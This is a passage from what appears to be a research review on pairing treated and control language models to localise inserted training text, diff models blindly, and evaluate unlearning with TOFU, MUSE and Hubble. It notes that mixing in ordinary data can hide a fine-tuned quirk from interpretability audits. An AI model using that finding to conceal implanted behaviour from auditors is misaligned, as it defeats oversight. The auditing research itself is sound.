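|---|---|---|
| Text with zero copies | Run the method on similar text that random assignment kept out of training, then ablate the neurons it selects | Much less damage than for inserted text |
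| Random neurons | Ablate the same number of random neurons in the same layers | Almost no effect on the inserted text |
| Different insertion | Run the method for the inserted text on a model that trained on some other insertion | No neurons whose removal matters much for the text |
| The control itself | Ablate the same neurons in the control | Little change in the control's loss on the text |

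The random-neuron test is the easiest to pass. In the Pythia results above, disabling random neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so almost any method that selects active neurons would beat it. The zero-copy test is harder because disabling neurons that handle biographies in general would damage inserted and held-out biographies alike. Even a good method may do some damage to held-out biographies, since all the biographies share a template, so researchers should look at the difference in damage between inserted and held-out biographies.

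A method can pass the random-neuron test and still fail to find a unique location. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined claims that a few neurons are responsible for false answers. Locating inserted text is a different problem, but the methods have similar weaknesses. They report that switching off the selected neurons had a small but significant effect, which switching off random neurons in the same layers didn't reproduce. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2% when the selected neurons were switched off. Yet 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had not selected. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the data and repeated the selection, two selections shared, on average, only 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either.

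Their results suggest two more checks for inserted text. One is to repeat the selection on resampled prompts, and the other is to ablate neurons highly correlated with the selected ones. If ablating the correlated neurons works equally well, the method has found one of several possible sets.

*Hubble* already has most of what these placebos require. It randomly assigned some texts zero copies, and its models with insertions from a single area can serve as the paired models with a different insertion. For example, a researcher could look for one of the inserted biographies in the model that received only copyright insertions. Wei and colleagues also gave the models separate input and output embeddings to support methods such as the logit lens, which converts a hidden state directly into token predictions.

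Few studies, if any, seem to have used *Hubble* or another pair pretrained from scratch to test localisation in this way. The experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Boglioni and colleagues continue from existing checkpoints, and the TULIP pair is fine-tuned. The ablation, zero-copy and random-neuron tests could begin with *Hubble*'s released treated models, because these tests don't compare neurons across models. Patching, or ablating the same neurons in the control, would first require checking that neurons in one model correspond to the same neurons in the other.

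## Can interpretability methods tell what was inserted by comparing the two models?

Interpretability methods can often tell what was inserted if researchers fine-tuned the treated model on a single subject. They do much worse when the same material was a small part of a broader training run, and the main published tests don't cover pairs made in pretraining.

### The blind test

The localisation methods in the previous section use the inserted text to search for the parts of the model that depend on it. In a blind test, an investigator gets the treated model and the control but not the text and has to work out what the text was about. Model diffing means comparing the weights or activations of two related models to find what changed.

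The investigator is usually another language model that isn't given the answer. This makes the test simple to repeat and avoids relying on people who know the answer, since they can easily read it into a list of suggestive words. A second language model, which is given the answer, grades the investigator's description.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, graded investigators' answers from 1 to 5. One of their models had trained on documents containing false facts about baking, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. An investigator got a 2 for naming cake baking as the subject, and a higher grade only for naming specific false facts. This distinction matters because inserted text also changes a model's predictions on related text, so a method can identify the subject without finding any trace of a particular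 document.

### Reading the average difference in activations

Minder and colleagues call their method the activation difference lens. It has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, which need not have anything to do with the insertion.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the control's activation from the treated model's at each of the first five token positions, and average over the samples.
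3. Translate the averages into words. The logit lens converts an average difference into a list of likely tokens. A second tool, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt made of words followed by copies of themselves, so that the model's next prediction tends to name whatever the inserted vector represents.
4. Steer the treated model, which means adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests. The multiple is the largest that leaves the answers coherent.

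For N samples x and token position j, the average difference is

δⱼ = (1/N) Σ [h_treated,ⱼ(x) − h_control,ⱼ(x)]

where h is the activation. Averaging cancels changes that depend on the particular sample and keeps any shift that is present in all of them. The subtraction also needs the two models to share coordinates, which is a reasonable assumption for a fine-tuned model and its base.

One of the models was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, as in the subliminal learning experiments. Patchscope's top tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output included a cat-themed coffee.

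### The investigator's scores

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven base models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most were fine-tuned on documents containing false facts, and the others on harmful advice, the cat-related numbers, or a game in which the model hides a secret word.

The main investigator, GPT-5, received the token lists and the steered answers, and could send a limited number of prompts to both models. A baseline investigator received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could also send prompts.

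| Information given to the investigator | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences were far more informative than 50 conversations with the models. The investigator was still much better at naming the subject than at describing what the model had learned about it.

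### Why these models may be too easy

Every document in a narrow fine-tuning set is about the same subject. Minder and colleagues suspected that a model can lower its loss on such a set by representing the subject all the time, even when the input is about something else. That would explain why the subject shows up when the model processes random web pages.

To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the base model. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the constant shift is a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, differed so much from its base model that replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage.

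They then added ordinary web text to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the subject much harder to identify. With equal numbers of each, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the baseline level, but the model also learned the false facts less well, which may account for some of the drop. The other models showed the same trade-off to a lesser degree.

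A method could therefore do well on all 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and find nothing in a model from *Hubble*, which is a serious objection to using the fine-tuned models as tests. In the smaller *Hubble* corpus, only about one token in 1,250 belongs to an insertion. A constant shift towards the insertions' subject matter would improve predictions on those tokens but probably worsen them on the rest, so training is unlikely to produce one. Any change is more likely to appear only on related text, and averaging over unrelated text would then remove most of it.

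When Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, the difference also included everything the models had learned in becoming assistants. The investigator still did about as well, so a large unrelated change doesn't necessarily hide an insertion. But this comparison covered only insertions made by narrow fine-tuning at the end of training.

The objection also matters less if the aim is to check a model that someone has fine-tuned on a small dataset, because narrow fine-tuning is then the actual subject of the test rather than a stand-in for pretraining.

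### Crosscoders

A crosscoder can find changes between the two models even if they appear only on certain texts. It is a small network trained to represent both models' activations as combinations of a shared set of latents. A latent is a direction in activation space that ideally corresponds to one concept, and only a few latents are active on any piece of text.

If fⱼ(x) is the strength of latent j on text x, the crosscoder reconstructs the two activations as

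h_control(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) cⱼ + b_control

h_treated(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) tⱼ + b_treated

Each latent has the same strength for both models, but it has one vector for the control (cⱼ) and another for the treated model (tⱼ). If cⱼ is near zero and tⱼ isn't, the latent seems to exist only in the treated model. Researchers then read the texts on which it is most active, or steer with it, to find out what it represents.

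A crosscoder has separate vectors for each model, so the two models don't need common coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes crosscoders trained on 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model. Researchers could therefore use a crosscoder on pairs whose initial weights may not match.

A latent that seems specific to the treated model may be an artefact, however. The original crosscoders kept the number of active latents low by adding a penalty to the loss, which for each latent is

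fⱼ(x) (‖cⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model. In complete shrinkage, the concept is present in both models but weaker in the control, and the penalty pushes cⱼ to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a control-only latent and a treated-only latent. It can do this because, when the latents activate with equal strength, the total penalty is f‖c‖ + f‖t‖ whether it uses one shared latent or two separate ones.

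Their check, latent scaling, starts with a latent that appears only in the treated model. They find the multiple of it that best reconstructs the control's activations, then divide that by the multiple that best reconstructs the treated model's. The ratio is near zero if the concept is really absent from the control and near one if it is equally present in both.

The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the original kind of crosscoder, they found 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. A newer kind, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty on length with a fixed limit on the number of active latents per batch, so splitting a concept across two latents uses up two places instead of one. Most of the chat-specific latents it found passed the check, including recognisable concepts such as requests for harmful instructions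 and false statements by the user.

This result partly answers the objection, since chat training is much broader than fine-tuning on cake recipes. But nobody knows everything that chat training changed, so the result can't show what share of the changes a crosscoder finds. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

After narrow fine-tuning, a crosscoder tends to use its limited number of active latents on concepts common to both models, because a concept that is rarely active contributes little to the reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserved 80% of the latents for differences between the models and added a loss term for predicting those differences. Their version found a latent that could control the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten models they tested, while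 ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in only four or five.

They also gave a grader the texts on which each latent was most active, along with steered answers. The grades were similar to the best ones for activation differences, except on the cat-loving model, where activation differences did better. The test wasn't fully blind, because the crosscoder's training texts included the fine-tuning data by default, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving that data out made no qualitative difference.

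### Does the result depend on how the text was taught?

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by teaching models the same behaviour in different ways. They made seven versions of OLMo 2 1B for each of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

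The researchers made six versions by fine-tuning a finished model on documents, example conversations, or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, integrated version, they repeated OLMo's own DPO stage with the quirk built into its data. The modified examples made up about 2.4% of that data for the cake facts and 1.8% for submarines.

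A quirk is easier to find in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers made the comparison fairer by adjusting the training until all versions showed the quirk about equally often. The Italian food models, for example, showed it in 9% to 15% of answers to relevant prompts.

The table gives the results of applying the logit lens to activation differences. Each figure is the total probability of quirk-related tokens among the top 100, at the best of three layers.

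| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | excluded |

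For the submarine quirk, the best score is 20 times the worst, and the training methods rank differently for each quirk. Many of the smaller figures are no higher than noise, and the integrated model's 2.4% for Italian food isn't either. The researchers excluded two submarine models because an investigator could identify the quirk from their ordinary answers.

They also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator who read the oracles' descriptions identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% for the integrated versions. The average was also low, at 16.3%, for models that had learned a quirk by imitating another quirky model's answers.

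These results support the objection, because the most realistic version was usually among the hardest to read. But they also complicate the explanation, because mixing in unrelated data doesn't reliably hide a quirk, at least in equal amounts. With oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing how the submarine data was produced also affected the scores, even though the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often.

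To check whether these differences were training noise, Szablewski and colleagues trained each version of the cake model with the data in three different orders. The scores varied much less between orders than between training methods. But the interpretability methods had trouble identifying what was inserted in most of the cake models, and scores close to zero can't vary much. The researchers didn't have the resources to repeat the check for the other quirks.

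Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma 3 1B mattered more. The ranking of training methods was largely similar for Italian food but quite different for the cake facts. A diffing method that works on one family of models may therefore need testing again on another.

### How much does the control help?

Comparing the treated model with a control helped greatly in the clearest cases. Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the submarine model trained on unmixed conversations. Quirk-related tokens had a total probability of 68.7% when they used the difference in activations between the two models, but about 0.001% when they used the treated model's activations alone at the same layer.

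Access to the control model also changed which training methods seemed to produce models that are easy to interpret. On Italian food, oracles given only the treated model's activations scored about the same for all seven versions, but the scores of oracles given the activation differences between the two models varied widely across versions. A ranking of models by how easy they are to interpret may therefore apply only to investigators who have a control.

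The choice of control also affected some results. The main comparisons used the checkpoint from before the DPO stage. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a model that had gone through the ordinary DPO stage, with its data in a different order. An integrated version and this second control form almost a minimal pair, since they share a starting checkpoint and nearly all their DPO data. Oracles and steering often gave similar results with either control, but the logit lens results differed widely.

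### A null test for diffing methods

The logit lens always returns a list of tokens, and an investigator who has to describe an insertion will describe one even if there isn't any. A diffing method therefore needs a null test, the counterpart of the seed floor, in which researchers run it on two models that don't differ by any meaningful insertion and count the false positives.

In a useful null pair, the models differ only in seed or only in data with no topic to identify. For methods that subtract activations, a seed-only pair should share initial weights and differ only in data order. Speck and Shepard's random-character models would suit a pair that differs only in data, because they drifted far enough from their controls to give a diffing method a real difference to misinterpret.

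The investigator also has to be allowed to answer that it found nothing. Researchers can then measure two things:

- the share of null pairs for which the investigator names a subject
- the share of its answers on null pairs that would have earned a passing grade for the real insertion.

The second figure shows how often a vague answer succeeds by luck. If an investigator passes on 60% of real pairs, and 15% of its answers on null pairs would also have passed, only the excess of 45 points is evidence that the method works. The test also needs enough null pairs, since an investigator that makes no false claims in 20 pairs could still have a true false-claim rate of up to 14%.

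*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) applies the same reasoning to fine-tuning recipes. It judges every measured effect against the spread between runs that differ only in seed, and reports that this spread was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. Comparing internal activations involves more choices than comparing test scores, so a null test is at least as necessary when comparing activations.

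The published checks on diffing methods are weaker. Kassem and colleagues ran their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means a latent is equally strong in both models, all the latents reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none could control the model's behaviour. The crosscoder therefore didn't invent differences between identical models, but this check doesn't cover the drift that separates two real training runs.

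They also say that their method had no false positives, but for this comparison they counted the models in which a method found no working latent, which are misses. They picked three latents per model, and in most cases only the top one had a systematic effect, so the other two were false positives by the usual definition.

Szablewski and colleagues estimated the rate of false matches by having the judge for one quirk grade models trained on another. For oracles, the upper bounds were between 2.7% and 6.4% at one layer and zero at the other. Nearly all the false matches came from a single prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines, so even supposedly unrelated text can suggest a subject. This is a good check on the judge, but every model tested had learned some quirk, so it can't show how often an investigator would report a quirk in a model that had none.

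The same project has two models that could be used for a proper null test. The original OLMo DPO model and the researchers' copy of it were trained on the same data in a different order, so they differ in little more than the random seed. Running the oracles and investigators on them would show how often these methods name a quirk when neither model has one.

### Pairs made in pretraining

None of these papers includes a blind test on a pair of models made to differ in pretraining. Szablewski and colleagues did not test quirks learned in pretraining, but they expect them to be harder to find because the traces would be more spread out and more entangled with everything else the model learned.

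Suitable pairs already exist. In the OLMo 2 pair that Banaei and colleagues made, most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and its effect extended to other papers. An investigator might therefore be able to tell that the inserted text included scientific papers, but probably couldn't identify any individual paper. Both models start from the same checkpoint, so it is reasonable to subtract one model's activations from the other's, provided that a null test accounts for differences in hardware and software.

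*Hubble*'s single-area models would allow a simpler test, in which an investigator has to say which insertions a model received: copyright, privacy or test-question. A random guess would be correct one time in three. A crosscoder would be the safer method because the treated models and their controls may not share initial weights.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared run would provide the hardest test, since an investigator would have to list the insertions from ten experiments without knowing how many there were. Researchers could count both the investigator's correct claims and the false ones.

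## How does the control model serve as the reference for unlearning?

A control model shows how the treated model would have behaved if it had never been trained on the forget set. An unlearning method should produce the same behavior without full retraining, so researchers can score an unlearned model by how closely it matches the control. The best current methods often match the control on the forget set, but they still damage what the model learned from similar text.

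### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure. A(D) is then the original model, and A(D ∖ F) is a model trained on everything except F. An unlearning method U starts from the original model and changes its weights. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), F, D) and A(D ∖ F) have the same distribution

Both are distributions because each seed gives different weights. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) notes that retraining all or part of the model is the only known way to achieve exact unlearning in neural networks.

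Most methods therefore aim for an approximate version, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace to differential privacy. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible weights,

P[A(D ∖ F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε P[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Exact unlearning is the case where ε and δ are both zero.

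For example, let R be the set of weights with which a model answers a certain question correctly, and suppose 20% of retrained models do so. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models would have to answer it correctly. A method that always removed the answer would fail, because some retrained models get it right without having seen the forget set.

The definition covers weights as well as answers because it assumes that an adversary can inspect the weights, as *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) explains. Researchers have proved that some methods satisfy the definition for simple (convex) models or under special training conditions. But according to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), most unlearning work only tests this empirically.

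### One control or several?

A single control model is one draw from A(D ∖ F), so an unlearned model doesn't have to match it exactly. If a developer discards the treated model and trains a new one without the forget set, using a new seed, the unlearning is exact by definition, but the new model's weights would be far from those of the matched control. In Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 experiment, two controls with different seeds were more than twice as far apart as a treated model and its own control. Measured by weight distance to a single control, the unchanged treated model would therefore look better than the retrained one.

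Training several control models with different seeds shows how much scores vary from the seed alone. If one control answers 12% of the forget-set questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 18%, we can't tell whether the method has failed. If five controls score between 9% and 20%, then 18% is within the normal range, but if they all score between 11% and 13%, the unlearned model probably retains some of the forget-set information. The unlearning method also needs to be run on several treated models, because its results vary too.

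A few seeds are enough to compare average scores but not to verify the formal definition. If none of eight retrained models answers a question correctly, the true share of retrained models that would answer it correctly could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The definition also covers every possible set of weights, so no list of tests can establish that a method satisfies it.

### TOFU's statistical test

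In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tested whether unlearning methods could remove what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference was the same base model fine-tuned only on the pairs about the remaining authors. Since the authors don't exist, the fine-tuning data should be the only source of facts about them.

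For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased correct answer

The ratio divides the probability of the wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the correct answer, with each probability adjusted for answer length. It uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording. If the adjusted probabilities are 0.1 for the wrong answers and 0.5 for the correct one, the ratio is 0.2, so the model favours the correct answer. A model that knows nothing about the author should have a ratio of around 1.

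A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the reference model. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives the probability that a gap at least that large would arise by chance if the distributions were the same. This probability, the p-value, is the forget quality, and a high value means the test found no clear difference.

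However, a high p-value can also result from having too few questions. With 20 forgotten authors (400 questions), a gap of about 0.10 is enough to push the p-value below 0.05. With two authors (40 questions), the gap has to reach about 0.30, so a method could pass the smaller test with a gap that would clearly fail the larger one. The test also compares the two sets of ratios as a whole, so a model can pass while differing from the reference on many individual questions.

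The score also depends on which answers are used. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared the unlearned model with the reference on both the original and the paraphrased answers, and found that forget quality differed significantly between the two.

The four baseline methods in the original paper did poorly, and Maini and colleagues called existing methods weak attempts at unlearning. Those scores are now out of date, but Kim and colleagues still used the test in September 2026 to compare unlearned models with their TOFU control.

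### MUSE's six criteria

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses longer texts and a wider set of criteria. One forget set is BBC news articles and the other is the Harry Potter novels, which Wei and colleagues wrongly describe as fan fiction. Three criteria concern the data owner, who wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that the text was in its training data. The other three concern the developer, who wants the model to keep its other knowledge, handle large forget sets and withstand repeated removal requests.

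The reference matters most for the privacy criterion. Take the AUC here as the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set text looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen text it never trained on. The privacy score is then

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

and papers usually multiply it by 100. For a retrained model the AUC is normally close to 0.5. If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.2, the score is −60, because the forget set still looks too familiar. If its AUC is 0.9, the score is +80. The text then looks stranger to the model than text it has never seen, which also reveals that someone tried to remove it. Without a reference, a researcher might mistake this second failure for especially thorough unlearning.

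Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on 7-billion-parameter models in 2024. Most reduced memorisation to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. The methods also often damaged the models' other abilities and handled repeated unlearning requests badly.

The models in TOFU and MUSE learned the forget set in fine-tuning, so researchers can easily produce the reference by repeating the fine-tuning without that set. However, the results may not carry over to text learned in pretraining.

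### Unlearning text from pretraining

Wei and colleagues used *Hubble* to test unlearning on text that a model had learned in pretraining. They chose the 8-billion-parameter treated model trained on 500 billion tokens, and two kinds of inserted text: passages from rarely downloaded books and the synthetic biographies. For each kind, they used three sets:

- Unlearn is half of the texts that the model saw 256 times, and serves as the forget set.
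- Keep is the other half of those texts, which the model should still remember.
- Unseen contains texts of the same kind that were never inserted.

Random assignment makes the three sets comparable. A method has to remove one biography while preserving another that follows the same template. This is harder than removing the Harry Potter novels while preserving pages from a fan wiki, as in MUSE.

Wei and colleagues tested three methods. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction. Representation Rerouting (RR) trains the model so that its activations on that text point away from their original direction. Saturation-Importance (SatImp) lowers the probability of the forget set's tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others. All three used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain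 set to protect general knowledge.

For the book passages, the researchers measured log-likelihood per token. For the biographies, they gave the model the text leading up to a personal detail and checked whether it chose the right detail from a list. They tried many settings for each unlearning method, and the options they list allow 54 combinations for RMU, 18 for SatImp and 8 for RR, so RR had the fewest chances of a good result.

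None of the three methods reached the target. They made the model forget the Unlearn texts but also damaged its performance on the Keep and Unseen texts. SatImp generally came closest, even though it had a third as many combinations as RMU.

WikiText might have failed to protect the inserted texts because it is too different from them. Wei and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the Keep texts themselves as the retain set. The overall pattern was the same, and RMU and RR did even worse. Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods remove knowledge about a whole type of text instead of only the selected examples.

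### The composite target

*Hubble*'s control model lacks every inserted text, so it isn't strictly a retrained reference, which would lack only the forget set. An unlearned model that matched the control everywhere would have lost the Keep texts too. Wei and colleagues therefore use a composite target that combines the control's performance on the Unlearn texts with the treated model's performance on everything else.

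Here is an invented example with biographies, scored by log-likelihood in nats per token.

| Model | Unlearn | Keep | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | −0.20 | −0.20 | −2.40 |
| Control | −2.60 | −2.60 | −2.60 |
| Composite target | −2.60 | −0.20 | −2.40 |
| Unlearned | −2.36 | −1.10 | −2.50 |

On the Unlearn texts, the treated model is 2.40 nats better than the control. The unlearned model has lost 2.16 nats of this advantage, so it has forgotten 90% of what it should. But it has also lost 0.90 nats on the Keep texts, which is 38% of an advantage it should have kept in full. On the Unseen texts, it has lost half of the 0.20 nats that the treated model gained from training on similar biographies.

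Averaging these results into one score would hide the main problem. A method that erased every insertion would match the control exactly on all three sets but miss the composite target by 2.40 nats on the Keep texts.

The composite target is also slightly wrong for the Unlearn texts. A model retrained without them would still have trained on the other biographies, so spillover would probably make it better than the control at predicting the Unlearn texts. Its score in the example would be close to −2.40, the treated model's score on comparable texts outside its training data. Measured against −2.40 instead of −2.60, the unlearned model has forgotten 98% of what it should.

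A model that hit the composite target exactly would score lower on the forgotten biographies than on biographies it had never seen, and PrivLeak penalises this as over-unlearning. The treated model's score on the Unseen texts is therefore probably a better target for the forget set than the control's score. It may be a little too high, since removing the Unlearn texts would also remove some of the spillover, but *Hubble* already has the data to calculate it.

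### How close do current methods come?

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, tested a newer method on *Hubble*, TOFU and MUSE. SHRED doesn't need a retain set, because it tries to remove only the informative parts of each forgotten text:

1. Run the original model on the text and record the probability it gives to each token.
2. Select the tokens with the lowest probabilities, by default half of them. These tend to be names, dates and other specific details, while the rest are mostly ordinary phrasing.
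3. At the selected positions, set the probability of the memorised token to zero and rescale the others. A stronger version also removes the other likely tokens, to suppress paraphrases.
4. Train the model to match these altered predictions at the selected positions and its original predictions everywhere else.

The table compares the model before unlearning, the reference, and the model after SHRED. Overlap measures how closely the model's continuation of a forgotten text matches the original.

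| Test | Before | Reference | After SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hubble* biographies: overlap | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| *Hubble* biographies: MMLU accuracy | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| *Hubble* book passages: overlap | 0.197 | 0.169 | 0.176 |
| *Hubble* book passages: MMLU accuracy | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.505 |
| MUSE news: overlap | 0.584 | 0.208 | 0.202 |
| MUSE news: retained knowledge | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.389 |
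| MUSE news: PrivLeak | −99.8 | 0 | −12.2 |
| MUSE books: knowledge of the forgotten text | 0.594 | 0.289 | 0.237 |
| MUSE books: retained knowledge | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.519 |
| MUSE books: PrivLeak | −57.5 | 0 | −37.9 |

SHRED's clearest success was on the *Hubble* biographies, where it almost exactly matched the reference. The next best method, plain gradient ascent, left an overlap of 0.394, and RMU left 0.850. Gradient ascent matched SHRED on the book passages, but even the original model was only 0.028 above the reference there, so there was little memorisation to detect.

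These results don't show whether SHRED solves the problem that Wei and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues measured utility on *Hubble* only by MMLU accuracy and reported no score for the Keep texts. A model can retain its general knowledge even if a method damages its memory of other biographies. MMLU is also an awkward choice because some of its questions were inserted into the treated model's training data.

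The MUSE results suggest that unlearning still damages knowledge the model should keep. SHRED came close to the reference on overlap with the news articles, but its score for retained knowledge was 29% below the reference on news and 30% below on books.

On TOFU, SHRED's overall utility was slightly higher than the reference's (0.66 compared with 0.61), which Hu and colleagues count as an improvement. Overall utility is an average, and here it combines two large differences in opposite directions. The probability of correct answers about authors the model was supposed to remember was 0.74, compared with 0.99 for the reference. For questions about real authors, it was 0.25, compared with 0.07, apparently because SHRED reversed some of the damage that fine-tuning on TOFU had done to the model's general knowledge. Reversing that damage may make the model more useful, but it also makes it less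 like the reference.

Hu and colleagues also used the reference to test whether forgotten facts come back easily. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU pairs, then measured the probability of correct answers on the forget set. This probability rose by 0.05 for the reference, which shows how much a model can learn from the 40 pairs alone. It rose by 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for negative preference optimisation (NPO, which trains a model to treat the forgotten answers as undesirable) and 0.67 for RMU. SHRED resisted relearning much better than the other two methods, but its gain was still three times the reference's. Matching the reference's answers before this test didn't mean the information was gone, which is why researchers also compare the internals of unlearned models with those of the reference.

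### Is matching a retrained model the right goal?

One objection is that a retrained model may still know what the developer wants removed. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" covers two goals. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

A model retrained without a few documents about a subject can still learn the subject from the rest of a large corpus. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers, which often stayed fairly accurate on the forget set after retraining without it. If the original model hadn't memorised the deleted examples, it would already come close to matching the retrained model without any unlearning.

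Matching the reference is therefore not enough to remove dangerous knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues add that membership tests can mislead for the same reason. A model might show no sign of having trained on the forget set and still have learned everything in it from other sources.

One proposal is to keep a control model as the reference but change what is left out of its training data. For untraining, the reference is a model trained without the forget set. For unlearning a concept, it is a model trained without any example of that concept, even if the unlearning method receives only a few examples.

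*Hubble* can supply both kinds of reference, and the right one depends on the goal. If a developer has to remove one person's biography, the composite target is appropriate, and damage to the other biographies is a failure. If the goal is to use a sample of the inserted biographies to remove everything the model learned from all of them, the plain control is the better reference for the biographies. The damage to the Keep texts would then be a partial success, because it moved the model towards the control.

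Another objection is that a good unlearned model needn't behave like a retrained one. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about the birth date of Rajeev Majumdar, an invented author. The correct answer is 9 June 1951. The reference model gave a false date in August 1971, while a model trained by another method declined to answer. If Majumdar were real, he might well prefer the refusal, even though it doesn't match the reference.

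But a refusal could hide information the model still has, and reveal that someone asked for the data to be removed. Privacy is a good reason to prefer a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. For safety, a developer may reasonably want the model to know less than a retrained model would, or to refuse more often.

Even the made-up answers need checking, because they can be partly correct. SHRED's answer was 25 March 1951, and NPO's was 17 April 1951. Hu and colleagues classify both as successful forgetting, but both answers contain the correct year. This could be a coincidence. Comparing them with the answers of several retrained models would show how often a model outputs 1951 without having been trained on text about the author.

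For some unlearning goals, there is no usable retrained model to serve as a reference. WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, measures success by how close accuracy falls to the 25% expected from guessing. Researchers usually apply it to models whose full training data they don't control, so they can't retrain those models without the data that teaches this knowledge.

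The documents supplied for unlearning don't determine what to remove either. Hu and colleagues found that 46% of the correct answers to the cybersecurity questions shared a keyword with these documents, but only one of the five matches they inspected involved knowledge that could help answer the question. They estimate that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10–15% of the questions from the documents, though five examples are too few for a reliable estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, removing only what a model learned from these documents would barely lower its score, so a method that brings accuracy close to 25% must be removing or disrupting much more.

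## Does an unlearned model also match the control internally?

An unlearned model usually doesn't match the control internally, at least in image classifiers, where researchers have run most of the internal tests. Many unlearned classifiers never predict the forgotten class, but their hidden layers still differ from those of a retrained model, and some relearn the class faster than the retrained model does. Some published figures overstate how much information is left, though, because a model that never saw the data can also score well on the same tests.

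### How identical outputs can hide a difference

The last layer of a classifier turns the features (the activations of the layer before it) into one score per class. Suppose there are two features and the last layer gives the second zero weight. A retrained model with features (2, 0) and an unlearned model with features (2, 5) then give the same answer, even if the second feature identifies every image of the forgotten class.

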